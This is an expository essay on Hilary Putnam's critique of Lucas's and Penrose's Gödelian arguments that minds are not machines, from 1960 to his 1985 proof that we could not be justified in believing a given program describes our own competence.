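# Hilary Putnam on Gödel's Theorem and Whether Minds Are Machines, 1960 to 1985

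## Gödel's theorems and the argument that minds are not machines

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about the limits of mathematical proof. These incompleteness theorems show that no fixed set of axioms and rules can prove every truth of ordinary arithmetic without also proving contradictions. Computers also follow fixed rules, and from the 1950s on several writers used the theorems to argue that minds are not machines. According to this Gödelian argument, whatever rules a machine follows, a human being can recognise some truth that those rules cannot prove. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam (1926–2016) rejected the argument in 1960, when he thought of the mind as a kind of computer. In "Reflexive Reflections" (1985) he used the same mathematics to argue that if some program completely described how we ought to reason, we could not be justified in believing that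 it did.

The thesis under attack is mechanism, the claim that some Turing machine (an idealised computer) can represent a human mind. In *Gödel’s incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, the logician Solomon Feferman formulates a version precise enough for a theorem to bear on it, which says that the mathematical theorems humans have proved or could prove are exactly the theorems of some formal system. This version concerns only mathematics, so a person could accept it while doubting that rules govern the rest of mental life. But if it is false, mechanism about the mind as a whole is also false.

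### Programs and formal systems

A formal system consists of an exactly specified language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires that an algorithm be able to decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones, and a computer can check it. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), which has a handful of axioms about zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of mathematical induction.

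A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every sentence in its language. A system is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems are unsound. Much confusion about Gödel's theorems comes from treating the two properties as the same.

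Alan Turing described his machines in the 1930s by breaking down what a human clerk does when calculating by rule. The machine has a tape divided into squares and scans one square at a time. A finite table of instructions specifies, for each symbol the machine might find there, whether to write or erase, whether to move left or right, and which instruction to follow next. Nothing limits the length of the tape or the running time.

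A formal system is much the same thing as a Turing machine that prints sentences. One can turn the system into such a machine by numbering every finite list of sentences and having the machine check the lists in order. Whenever a list is a correct proof, the machine prints its last line. It eventually prints every theorem, and it prints nothing else.

Conversely, a machine that prints sentences of arithmetic for ever can be turned into a formal system. Its output cannot always serve directly as the axioms, because a formal system needs an algorithm for recognising axioms, and a sentence that has not yet been printed may still appear later. The logician William Craig solved this by replacing the nth printed sentence with an axiom that repeats it n times, joined by "and". One can test a candidate axiom by counting the repetitions, running the machine until it has printed that many sentences,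 and checking whether the last one matches. The resulting system proves what the machine prints and whatever follows from it by logic. In a postscript that Feferman quotes, Gödel himself defined a formal system simply as "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas".

The phrase "plus whatever follows by logic" matters to the later dispute. If a program prints a sentence today and its negation in a million years, the corresponding system is inconsistent and proves every sentence, even though the program's actual output may look sensible throughout.

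### What Gödel proved

By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if S is a consistent formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), then there is a true arithmetical sentence G, called the Gödel sentence of S, that S does not prove.

By the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent formal system S that includes PA proves Con(S), the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of S.

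Gödel first coded sentences and proofs as numbers. "The list with number n is a proof in S of the sentence with number m" then becomes a statement about n and m that the language of arithmetic can express. He then used the diagonal method to construct a sentence G such that PA proves that G holds if and only if S does not prove G.

If S proved G, some number would code that proof. Checking this is a finite calculation, and S can reproduce any finite calculation, so S would also prove that a proof of G exists. By the equivalence, S would then prove not-G as well as G, and so be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, it does not prove G, and since G is true exactly if S does not prove it, G is true.

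Calling G undecidable usually means that S proves neither G nor not-G. To show that S does not prove not-G, Gödel needed a stronger assumption than consistency. He assumed that S is ω-consistent, meaning that there is no property such that S proves, for each individual number, that the number lacks it, and also proves that some number has it. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser used a different sentence to show that if S is consistent, it proves neither that sentence nor its negation. If PA is consistent, it does not prove its own Gödel sentence, so adding the negation of that sentence to PA as a new axiom gives a system that is also consistent. The new axiom is false, however, so the enlarged system is consistent but unsound.

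The second theorem comes from carrying out the argument for the first inside arithmetic. That argument is elementary enough to formalize in PA, so PA proves the conditional "if Con(S), then G". If S proved Con(S), it would also prove G, which a consistent S does not do.

The theorems show that certain truths are unprovable in a given system, not that they are unprovable in every system. S does not prove G, but adding G as an axiom gives a system that proves it in one line and has a new Gödel sentence of its own. Similarly, the unprovability of Con(S) in S does not prevent mathematicians from establishing the consistency of S by other means. The theorems do not apply to some nontrivial theories, such as arithmetic with addition but without multiplication, for which a complete system exists, but they apply to the usual axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics.

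### From the theorems to the mind

The philosopher Ernest Nagel and the writer James R. Newman ended their short popular book *Gödel's Proof* (1958) by discussing calculating machines. They reasoned that a machine works by fixed instructions, and that any fixed axiomatic method leaves countless problems in number theory unsolved. Salmon (2001), in *The Limits of Human Mathematics*, quotes their conclusion that the human mind is "far more complex and subtle than any nonliving machine yet envisaged". The words "yet envisaged" allow that a better machine might match the mind, but in the same passage they also say that the resources of the human intellect "cannot be fully formalized", which rules this out.

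John Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, read his paper *Minds, Machines and Godel* to the Oxford Philosophical Society in October 1959 and published it in 1961. In its first sentence, he says that Gödel's theorem seems to him to prove mechanism false. The steps of his argument, including the consistency premise, are as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine M is an adequate model of the mind, so that M can produce as true whatever a mind can.
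2. M has a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, and the sentences M can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system S.
3. Minds can do simple arithmetic, so M can too, and S includes it.
4. S is consistent.
5. By the first incompleteness theorem S does not prove its Gödel sentence G, and so M cannot produce G as true.
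6. Any rational being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
7. A mind can therefore do something that M cannot, and M is not an adequate model of the mind.
8. Nothing in the argument depended on which machine M was. No machine is an adequate model of the mind.

Step 2 again moves from a program to a formal system, and Lucas is careful about it. He allows the machine to be non-deterministic. It may contain a randomising device, such as one driven by the decay of radium atoms, provided that the device chooses only among permitted operations, "none of which could lead to inconsistency". Consistency is therefore part of his description of the machine well before he defends it. Step 5 is mathematics. The controversial steps are 4 and 6, and they depend on each other, because a person who follows Gödel's proof learns only that G is true if S is consistent.

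An obvious reply is to build G into the machine. Lucas answers that this produces a second machine, with a Gödel sentence of its own. A machine with a routine that adds Gödel sentences without end also has one, because the routine is itself a definite rule. Turing had raised a different objection in 1950, that a person can triumph in this way over only one machine at a time. Lucas accepts this but thinks it harmless, since he is trying to show only that minds are different from machines, not that they are better. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a particular machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* quotes his later description of the argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof", which applies only once someone makes a specific proposal.

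These replies work well enough against someone who agrees that the machine is consistent, but Putnam did not, and had told Lucas so before Lucas wrote the paper.

### Putnam enters the argument

In 1957 Lucas spent time at Princeton on a fellowship, where he attended Alonzo Church's courses on logic and tried out his half-formed idea on people he met, including Putnam. Putnam, who taught at Princeton and was a convinced materialist, was unmoved. He told Lucas that if he thought there was anything in the argument, he would have to become an Episcopalian as well as a theist.

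Putnam also raised a more useful objection, that human beings may be machines but inconsistent ones. An inconsistent system proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence, so step 5 fails. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Putnam with a second objection from these conversations, that we cannot establish our own consistency even if we are consistent. Lucas's paper attributes that objection to the logician Hartley Rogers and only the first to Putnam.

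Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves, but that their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies". They withdraw one side when someone points out the clash, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert both sides and anything else besides. This seems right about how people behave, but it does not fully establish step 4, because a set of principles can contain a contradiction that nobody has yet found. Lucas acknowledges this, citing naive set theory, which looked like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. If the same happened to arithmetic, he says, we would start again with a system "believed to be consistent, but not provably so". He still holds that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it in order to think at all. Putnam's published criticism centres on whether such an assumption entitles anyone to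 say that they see G to be true.

By then Putnam had also criticized Nagel and Newman in print on a narrower matter. His review of their book appeared in the April 1960 issue of *Philosophy of Science* and was harsh enough that they asked the journal for space to respond. Nagel and Newman (1961), in *Putnam's Review of Gödel's Proof*, repeat his charges before answering them: that their central chapter "culminates in an extremely serious misstatement", and that they never give the proof that G is unprovable. They took this as an attack on their competence. Feferman (2009), in a lecture in Nagel's honour, says the review lists several errors and calls the misstatement of the first theorem and of Rosser's improvement the most egregious. The issue is technical but substantive. In a footnote Putnam observes that, if elementary number theory is consistent, the predicate in Rosser's sentence is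 equivalent to Gödel's predicate for "provable". This does not make the two sentences equivalent, because each applies its predicate to a different number.

### Why a person might be a Turing machine

Putnam had his own reasons for defending the idea that minds are machines. In the 1960s he introduced the view, which became widely known as functionalism, that a person's mental states are computational states of a Turing machine. He later gave it up, and in his 1990 Gifford Lectures at St Andrews he looked back on what had made it attractive.

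Putnam's Gifford Lecture *The Project of Artificial Intelligence* begins with the materialist idea that a human being is a living body, that the body obeys the laws of physics, and that any system that obeys Newton's laws is at least metaphorically a machine. A physical system can obey Newton's laws without being a Turing machine, so the term "Turing machine" did not make the metaphor exact, although it had seemed to. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a system governed by the classical wave equation can evolve from a state that a Turing machine can compute into one that no Turing machine can. Putnam says in his own defence that nobody knew this in the early 1960s.

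Putnam also had a second argument, which does not assume that nature is computable. A human life is finite, and what a person says and does matters to psychology only as far as other people can perceive it with their unaided senses, so a description of limited accuracy is enough. Over any finite period, a computable function can approximate a continuous process to any fixed accuracy. The circumstances that might affect the person also vary within a finite range, and we need to know these circumstances only approximately because the laws of motion are continuous. A finite collection of computable functions therefore covers every case. A Turing machine could pick the right function and use it to predict and simulate everything the person will say and do.

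Putnam later judged that this argument "proves too much and too little". It proves too much because it applies to anything with a finite lifetime whose behaviour we want to know only up to some accuracy. For example, it applies to the air around an aeroplane, which an engineer understands far better as a continuous fluid than as an automaton. The existence of a simulation therefore does not show whether it is a revealing picture of the thing simulated.

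Some thinkers hold that a Turing machine describes our competence, meaning how a person ought to reason if we ignore errors and limits of time and memory. They want the description to remain correct for someone who lives for ever and has unlimited paper. The argument does not support their view, because it assumes a finite life and a finite range of circumstances. Putnam concludes that even if materialism is true, there is no principled reason why a Turing machine must represent our competence.

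This second failing matters for the dispute with Lucas because a simulation of one finite life includes, by construction, every Gödel sentence the person will ever assert, so no theorem can be used to distinguish the simulation from the person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when a critic named Boyer objected in 1983 that a machine could copy any human being's finite output, Lucas replied that he was talking about what a living person can do, not what that person will turn out to have done. He and Putnam could at least agree that the mechanism worth arguing about is a claim about competence, and that the shortness of human life does nothing to establish it.

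## Putnam's criticism of the Gödelian argument, from 1960 to his review of Penrose

Putnam published his objection in "Minds and Machines", a paper in Sidney Hook's collection *Dimensions of Mind* (1960). Lucas's paper was not yet in print, so Putnam had Nagel and Newman in mind. He supposes that a Turing machine T represents him, meaning that T can prove exactly the mathematical statements he can. According to the Gödelian argument, he can then prove T's Gödel sentence U, which T cannot prove.

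Finding U is not the problem. As *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) explains, a single computable function produces such a sentence for any consistent machine from the machine's number. The problem is the claim to have proved U. In the summary of Putnam's passage that Fei gives in *The Boundary between Mind and Machine*, all that a person can prove is a conditional:

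*If T is consistent, then U is true.*

T can also prove that U is true if T is consistent. To prove U itself, Putnam would have to prove that T is consistent, which he thought unlikely if T is very complicated.

PA already proves this conditional, and T includes PA. The hypothesis that T proves whatever Putnam proves also guarantees, on its own, that T can prove it. Fei objects that T would first have to prove its own consistency, but one can prove a conditional without proving its antecedent. Fei's complaint about the word "true" is stronger, because PA cannot express truth in general. Strictly, T proves the arithmetical sentence "if Con(T), then U", which is all Putnam needs.

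Lucas later restated the objection as a point about where the words "I can see that" belong. I can see that if T is consistent, then U. But to distinguish the mind from the machine, one needs the claim that if T is consistent, then I can see that U, and this does not follow. Someone holding a closed box containing a coin can see that if the coin shows heads, it does not show tails. But if the coin shows heads, the person cannot see that it does not show tails, because the box is closed.

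Putnam also made the charge in his review of *Gödel's Proof*. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, quotes his verdict, "misapplication of Gödel's theorem, pure and simple", and reports Nagel and Newman's reply that Putnam had dogmatically assumed that a machine equivalent to the mind could construct every conceivable proof of its own consistency. Their reply puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Anyone who wants to refute the hypothesis that T matches Putnam has to show that Putnam can prove something T cannot, and so has to supply a proof that T is consistent. Putnam can point out that nobody has given such a proof without assuming that none exists.

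### Why Peano arithmetic is a misleading example

If we replace T with Peano arithmetic (PA), people can prove its consistency, which Putnam says they probably cannot do for a complicated machine. PA proves "if Con(PA), then G" but not Con(PA), so it cannot prove its Gödel sentence G. Mathematicians can prove G because Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that PA is consistent.

Gentzen assigned an ordinal to each proof in PA. Ordinals are numbers that continue the counting sequence beyond all the finite numbers. He showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another one with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so no proof of a contradiction exists. PA can prove for each ordinal Gentzen assigns that no endless descent starts from it, but it cannot prove this for all of them at once. Gentzen's proof goes beyond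 PA because it needs this general principle, called transfinite induction up to the ordinal ε₀.

Anyone who accepts the principle can conclude that PA is consistent and therefore that G is true, and so can prove more than PA can. But adding the principle to PA as an axiom gives another formal system, and a machine can print that system's theorems, including G. The person has therefore outdone one machine by using means that a second machine also has, and would need a new consistency proof to outdo the second.

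PA makes the Gödelian argument look stronger than it is because its axioms are few and familiar. Most mathematicians find them obviously true, so they hardly notice that PA's consistency is an additional premise. Krajewski contrasts PA with NF, a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. For decades nobody knew whether NF was consistent, so nobody could say whether its Gödel sentence was true, however well they understood Gödel's proof. Randall Holmes found a consistency proof, and Sky Wilshaw completed a computer-checked version in 2024. The proof is long and difficult, even though NF is far simpler than any program that might represent a mathematician.

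Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls Putnam's objection the best one available. He argues that a record of sensible behaviour is not enough for a person to know, without proof, that a machine is consistent, since someone who has shared your office for fifteen years could start saying completely insane things. Lucas sets a lower standard, on which we know something if we have adequate backing for it, even if we might conceivably be wrong. By that standard, long experience with the machine T might justify believing that T is consistent. But the mechanist should then be allowed to propose a machine that matches everything a person can justify, by evidence as well as by proof. The 1960 passage does not deal with such a machine.

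### Taking the mechanist's word for it

Lucas answered Putnam directly in a 1990 talk at the Turing Conference in Brighton, published as *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003). His answer relies on the rule that the mechanist moves first, by proposing a machine as a model of the mind. Before taking the proposal seriously, the mind may ask whether the machine is consistent. If the mechanist says no, the machine is not a plausible model of a mind. If the mechanist says yes, the mind has its missing premise "on the word of the mechanist", and can infer that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

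If a mechanist does not know whether the machine is consistent, Lucas asks whether the machine would affirm its own Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent. If it would not, there is at least one sentence it does not prove, so it is consistent and the Gödel sentence is true. Lucas says that a mechanist who cannot answer this either "has not done his home-work properly".

Putnam's objection was about whether a person can prove that the machine is consistent, and being told that it is consistent is not a proof. If we let the mind use what it has been told, we should let the machine use it too. With Con(T) as an added premise, T can derive U in one step from the conditional it already proves. Lucas can fairly repeat that T with an added premise is a different machine, but the person has also gained a premise. If we compare a person who has the premise with a machine that lacks it, the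 difference we find may come from the premise alone.

The case is more complicated if T is consistent but unsound, like PA with the negation of its Gödel sentence added. That system proves its own inconsistency, so adding the true premise that it is consistent produces a contradiction. This does not help Lucas, because a person whom that system represented would have proved the same falsehood and would reach the same contradiction if given that premise.

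David Lewis made a related point in "Lucas Against Mechanism II" (1979). If Lucas produces a machine's Gödel sentence only when someone accuses him of being that machine, then what he will assert depends on what people say to him. A machine's output could also depend on what people say to it, so we would have to compare Lucas's assertions with the machine's output after the same accusation. Gödel's theorem does not show that these differ.

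Lewis's earlier paper, "Lucas Against Mechanism" (1969), gives Lucas more credit. Lewis accepts the rule that if all the sentences a machine prints are true, we may add the sentence that expresses their consistency. If we start from PA and apply the rule without limit, we get a collection of truths that Lewis calls Lucas arithmetic, and no machine can generate it. But to apply the rule, someone has to verify that a machine's whole infinite output already belongs to the collection. Lewis sees no reason to believe that Lucas can always do this, so the result does not show that Lucas is not a machine.

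Krajewski also objects that a machine could put Lucas's question to the mechanist and respond appropriately to each answer. Constructing a Gödel sentence requires only the other machine's program and no informal insight, although Lucas says he has "got the hang" of a style of argument that no fixed program captures. Krajewski proves that anyone who relies on a fixed procedure will end up with contradictory answers. Suppose that for every consistent machine, the procedure gives a sentence that the machine does not print. Some machine K can run the procedure on all machines and print all the answers. If K's output were consistent, the procedure would give a sentence that K does not print. But K prints every sentence the procedure gives, so its output must be inconsistent.

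Lucas could avoid this by answering only consistent machines, but no program can list all and only the consistent machines. Krajewski argues that if Lucas relies on the mechanist to supply only consistent machines, he is assuming that the mechanist has a non-mechanical ability, which is close to what he set out to prove. Lucas replies that people can sometimes tell that a system is consistent, as they can with PA. That is true, and it is enough to refute a mechanist who proposes PA. But mechanists claim only that some machine represents the mind, and a person can believe this without being able to say which machine it is. Paul Benacerraf explored this possibility in 1967. Lucas calls such a claim vacuous, but a claim that something exists can be true even if nobody can produce an example.

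Lucas was also encouraged that his critics disagreed about where he went wrong. Some said that we might be consistent machines without being able to know it, and others that we might be inconsistent machines. Krajewski points out that together these objections cover every case, since we are either consistent or not. Putnam had made both objections, the first in print and the second in conversation.

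### A program we could write down but not understand

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist at Oxford, revived the Gödelian argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he defended it at length and concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. Putnam reviewed the second book for the *New York Times* and called its appearance "a sad episode in our current intellectual life". The American Mathematical Society reprinted the review in its *Bulletin* as *Shadows of the mind* (1995).

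The review begins with a new criticism of Lucas, that he confused two meanings of "the statement that S is consistent". One is the everyday claim that mathematicians' methods do not lead to contradictions. The other is the sentence that Gödel's theorem would yield for a formal version of those methods, which might state, for example, that a certain complicated function never takes the value zero. A mathematician can be confident of the everyday claim without knowing that the sentence about the function expresses it.

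Putnam thinks Penrose's own mistake is less technical. Penrose argues that no program we can know to be sound can simulate all of our mathematical competence. Putnam accepts this, given some reasonable assumptions and a strict sense of "know" that leaves no chance of error. If we knew a program was sound, we would also know that its Gödel sentence was true, and the program could not produce that sentence. But a program we cannot know to be sound might still simulate our competence perfectly.

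Penrose tries to rule this out for two kinds of program. The first has rules "simple enough to appreciate in a perfectly conscious way". It would be strange, he says, if a rule that we could understand but not justify always led to results that we could justify. The second is so complicated that nobody could even write down its description. He dismisses it on the ground that artificial intelligence could not then succeed in practice. Putnam replies that the difficulty of building such a machine is irrelevant to whether the brain could in principle be one.

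Putnam says that Penrose overlooked a possibility between these cases, a program that we could write down but could not understand. It might fit in a volume the size of the New York telephone book. Programmers already know that after enough patching nobody may be able to explain exactly how a program works, even one with only thousands of lines. A program for an idealised mathematician might have millions or billions. We might know that each rule the mathematician consciously relies on is sound, and the program might generate exactly those rules, yet we might be unable to tell from the printed code that it does.

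Translating the program into a formal system does not make it easier to understand. Putnam imagines a system with the rule "run the program in this book, and write down as a theorem whatever sentence it outputs". The rule takes one line to state, but we would have to understand the whole book to see that it is sound. Our failure to understand the book would not be a reason to doubt the rule or to think its success a miracle.

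Penrose replied in letters to the *New York Times*. Putnam discusses the second letter, published on 15 January 1995, in a footnote to the reprinted review. As Putnam reads it, Penrose tacitly admits that his discussion of simple programs does not cover the telephone-book case, and says that this case belongs with the programs too complicated to write down. Putnam answers that Penrose had explicitly limited that category to programs that humans cannot even describe. Putnam is right on this point, because the telephone-book program is by definition one that we can write down.

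Replying to other critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) argues that even if we could not understand a complicated program, we could understand the process that produced it, such as a learning procedure or a simulated form of natural selection. But someone may understand every line of a learning program and still not know whether the resulting system will accept only truths. Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced an algorithm for advanced mathematics, because our remote ancestors had no use for one. This is a reason to think such an algorithm improbable, but he concedes that it is logically possible. An argument from improbability is weaker than what the book called "a very clear-cut argument", which was Putnam's target. Penrose considered a different argument in the book to be the central one, and Putnam's review does not discuss it.

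### Mathematicians who change their minds

Real mathematicians make mistakes. If one of them kept proving theorems forever, as Gödel's theorem requires, the complete output would probably contain contradictions, so there would be no consistency to prove. Penrose says that mathematicians correct their errors on reflection. Putnam agrees, but points out that a program simulating them must then also be able to withdraw its earlier statements. He says that such programs exist and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to them.

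Putnam had studied this kind of computation in 1965. For example, a program can begin by labeling every machine consistent, then run all the machines for longer and longer and withdraw the label from any machine that produces a contradiction. For each machine, the program's answer is eventually right and never changes again. A program that cannot withdraw an answer once it has printed it cannot give the right answer for every machine. The sentences the revising program settles on are therefore not the theorems of any formal system, although the program itself is an ordinary one.

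Penrose replies to the problem of error that he is concerned with what mathematicians can see to be true in principle. Putnam thinks this changes the subject from actual mathematicians to an ideal one. He says it would be a great feat to discover which program an actual mathematician's brain runs. Discovering which program an ideal mathematician's brain would run is a different task, because it requires settling what ideal mathematics is like, which is a question about norms. Penrose feared that if no program we could know described our ideal mathematical output, something about us would be scientifically inexplicable. Putnam answers that the failure of norms to reduce to a computer program "is hardly a problem for physics".

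Penrose asks how mathematicians could strive for a non-computable ideal, and even come close to it, if they were only computers. The revising program is at least part of an answer. It follows fixed rules and corrects its mistakes, and its verdicts approach a standard that no ordinary program can meet. But when a machine has not yet produced a contradiction, the program cannot determine whether its own favourable verdict on that machine is final.

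## The proof in "Reflexive Reflections" that we could not know our own program

Gödel's theorems limit what we can prove, but people learn most things from evidence. Even if nobody could prove that a certain program matches a mathematician's reasoning, psychologists might discover it by experiment. In *Reflexive Reflections* (1985), nine years before he reviewed Penrose, Putnam published a proof that we could not learn it this way either. In *The Gödel Theorem and Human Nature* (2011), he traces the argument to a conversation with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that human beings have a "scientific faculty" as well as a faculty for language. Putnam asked him whether a Turing machine could represent our competence as a whole, and Chomsky said yes. Putnam immediately thought that, if so, we could never know which machine it was.

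Competence is how a person ought to reason, while performance is how the person actually reasons, including mistakes. A description of competence has to be right about what is justified as well as what is true. In *Representation and Reality*, Putnam (1988) describes a formal system whose only axiom is Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody had proved at the time. If the theorem is true, the system is sound and derives it in one line, but no mathematician would have accepted that line as a proof. A proof has to start from assumptions that a mathematician could, on reflection, see to be correct.

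### A version about proof alone

The 1988 book also has a simpler argument, which covers only mathematical proof. Suppose that a program P prints exactly the mathematical statements that human beings could in principle prove. Some of these statements are about other programs, and say that a certain program will produce an answer whatever whole number we give it. Each time P prints such a statement, we add the function that the program computes to a list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. We then define a new function:

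*d(n) = fₙ(n) + 1*

To calculate d(5), for example, we find the fifth function on the list, apply it to 5 and add 1. So d differs from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2, and from every other fₙ at n.

Suppose we could prove that P is sound. We could then prove that every function on the list always gives an answer, and therefore that d does too. Since P prints whatever we can prove, d would be on the list as some fⱼ. But then d(j) = fⱼ(j) + 1 = d(j) + 1, which is impossible. So if P is sound and prints everything we can prove, we cannot prove that P is sound.

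Putnam accepts that other kinds of evidence might reasonably lead us to believe that P describes our notion of proof. If P's proofs kept turning out to be good ones, we might come to believe it much as we accept a hypothesis in physics. *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments* (Buechner 2020) makes this its main objection. Buechner takes the idea from the logician Georg Kreisel, who pointed out in 1972 that Gödel's theorem does not exclude non-mathematical evidence for the soundness of a system. Buechner adds that cognitive science should not have to meet a standard of certainty that no other science meets. This is a good reply to the argument about d, but the 1985 proof is harder to answer because it covers evidence of every kind.

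### The Computational Liar

In the 1985 proof, P is a procedure that takes a sentence and a body of evidence and may or may not accept the sentence. We suppose that P accepts a sentence on some evidence exactly when that evidence would justify us in accepting it. Mathematical proof, statistical reasoning, experiments and other people's testimony all count as justification.

1. Gödel's diagonal method gives an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly if there is no evidence on which P accepts G.
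2. If P accepts G on some evidence, then G is false, and P has accepted a falsehood. P also goes wrong if it accepts not-G. Either not-G is false, or it is true and P accepts the false sentence G on some evidence.
3. We are justified in accepting P as a description of our competence only if we are justified in believing that P does not accept G on any evidence.
4. To believe that P does not accept G on any evidence is to believe G.
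5. Suppose that we are justified in accepting P. By steps 3 and 4, we are justified in accepting G. Since P accepts whatever we are justified in accepting, P accepts G. G is therefore false, and we are justified in accepting a false sentence of arithmetic, which Putnam assumes to be impossible.

In step 2, Putnam calls the error of accepting not-G an ω-inconsistency. P would accept that there is evidence on which it accepts G, while ruling out each particular body of evidence.

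Putnam calls the informal counterpart of G the Computational Liar. Buechner quotes it as "There is no evidence on which acceptance of the sentence CL is justified", where CL names that same sentence. In some theories of evidence, sentences have degrees of confirmation and are never simply accepted. For these theories, Putnam replaces "is justified" with "has instance confirmation greater than .5". Instance confirmation, a measure from Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, is roughly the probability that the next case will fit a generalisation. Carnap needed it because in his system a generalisation about infinitely many cases has probability zero, however many favourable cases we have seen. G is such a generalisation, since it concerns every possible body of evidence.

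The proof also works when P is not a program, because Step 1 requires only that the language of arithmetic can define which sentences P accepts on which evidence. Arithmetic can define the verdicts that Putnam's revising programs of 1965 settle on, so the proof applies to them too. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, makes the same point about Gödel's theorem. If we add every truth of arithmetic to the usual axioms of set theory, no computer can list the theorems of the resulting theory. But the theory's own language can define what the theory proves, so there is still a Gödel sentence that it does not prove. Putnam's result therefore cannot help to show that the mind is not a machine, because if it is correct, it holds equally for a non-computational mind that arithmetic can describe.

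The proof adapts the paradox of the knower, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. The paradox concerns a sentence that is true exactly if nobody knows it. If someone knew it, it would be true, because people can know only truths, and so nobody would know it. Therefore, nobody knows it. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so anyone who follows the reasoning does know it. To get from the proof to the knowledge, we have to know that whatever we know is true, which we can call knowing our own truthfulness. It isn't enough for whatever we know to be true. Putnam's version is about justification instead of knowledge, and a justified belief can be false. He therefore needs the extra assumption that evidence never justifies a mathematical falsehood, which he uses to support step 3 and to reach the contradiction in step 5.

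### What the proof leaves open

We might still be machines, because the proof allows for a program that describes our competence perfectly. It rules out only our being justified in believing that this particular program does so. The proof also allows us to know part of our competence. If P captures only some of our justified reasoning, we can accept G without P accepting it, just as mathematicians accept the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic (PA).

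McCullough describes how a mathematician might try to extend such partial knowledge to the whole. The mathematician keeps adding Gödel sentences to PA, notices that a program could do this, combines all the systems so far into one, and starts again from that system. Each system seems as trustworthy as the last. But if the mathematician formalizes all of this reasoning, including the step of trusting whatever has just been formalized, the resulting system proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

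An outsider with a different competence might know our program. McCullough imagines probes in a person's brain that detect beliefs directly. A "yes" light flashes if the person believes the answer to a question is yes, and a "no" light flashes if the person believes it is no. The experimenter asks, "Will the 'no' light flash?" If the person comes to believe the answer is no, the "no" light flashes and the belief is false. If the person believes the answer is yes, only the "yes" light flashes, and that belief is false too. Thinking harder does not help, but an onlooker can see that the "no" light will stay dark if the person makes no mistake. In the same way, an outsider could know that P describes us and that P never accepts G, and could therefore accept G without contradiction.

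But Putnam's proof implies that if the outsider told us all this, we could not be justified in believing it, no matter how reliable the outsider had been until then. This is strange, because testimony from reliable people normally justifies belief. It gives us a reason to look again at step 3.

The proof also does not rule out a complete theory of performance, which would be a program that predicts what people will say, including their mistakes. Such a program does not specify what people ought to accept, so someone could believe the theory without believing that the program never accepts a falsehood. Step 3 therefore does not apply to it.

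By 2011 Putnam had come to doubt that our competence is definite enough for it to be true or false that a program captures it. A human brain will fail long before it can work through an extremely long theorem, so a real mathematician can prove only finitely many theorems, and the boundary between what they can and cannot prove is vague. Chomsky also idealised, by supposing that speakers could go on producing longer and longer grammatical sentences, but his idealisation is precise because an algorithm defines it. If we use an algorithm to idealise the mathematician too, we are assuming that mathematical ability is computational. Putnam compares this ability to a sense of humour. A person can recognise a vast number of jokes as funny, but it does not follow that an algorithm defines everything a person with an ideal sense of humour would laugh at. On this view, the 1985 proof shows only what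 follows if our competence is well defined, which it probably is not.

### Whether arithmetic can express justification

Buechner doubts that the language of arithmetic can express "evidence", "acceptance" and "justified". If it cannot, there is no sentence G and the proof fails at step 1. An obvious answer is that no program could then capture justification either, which is even worse for a computational theory of the mind. Buechner replies that we may be able to formalize a notion that arithmetic cannot express. But Putnam is arguing against the hypothesis that a particular program accepts exactly what we are justified in accepting. Arithmetic can describe what any program does, so anyone who proposes such a program has already supplied the translation into arithmetic that Buechner asks for.

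Buechner also mentions a more useful result, published by Feferman in 1960. PA's axioms can be specified in unusual ways for which PA does prove the sentence expressing its consistency. What we can know about a system may therefore depend on how we describe it. Putnam made a similar distinction in 2011. We might know that our mathematical competence, whatever it is, is consistent, without knowing that the output of a particular numbered Turing machine is consistent. His proof is about the second kind of knowledge, where we are given the program.

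Buechner also objects that the proof undermines itself if it covers all our methods of reasoning. None of our methods could then establish its own consistency, so any of them might be inconsistent, and an inconsistent method could support the opposite of whatever we had concluded. Buechner infers that no belief would be justified, including belief in Putnam's proof. But a method's results can be justified even if the method might be inconsistent. Mathematicians had good reason to believe theorems of arithmetic long before Gentzen's consistency proof. The inference is also hard to reconcile with Buechner's own view that justification does not require certainty.

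### Putnam's second proof

Putnam said in 2011 that he had "always been dissatisfied" with the assumption that evidence never justifies believing a mathematical falsehood. People who accept empirical methods in mathematics have good reason to reject that assumption. For example, the Mertens conjecture held for the billions of numbers that mathematicians had tested, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. People who had believed it because of those tests were arguably justified.

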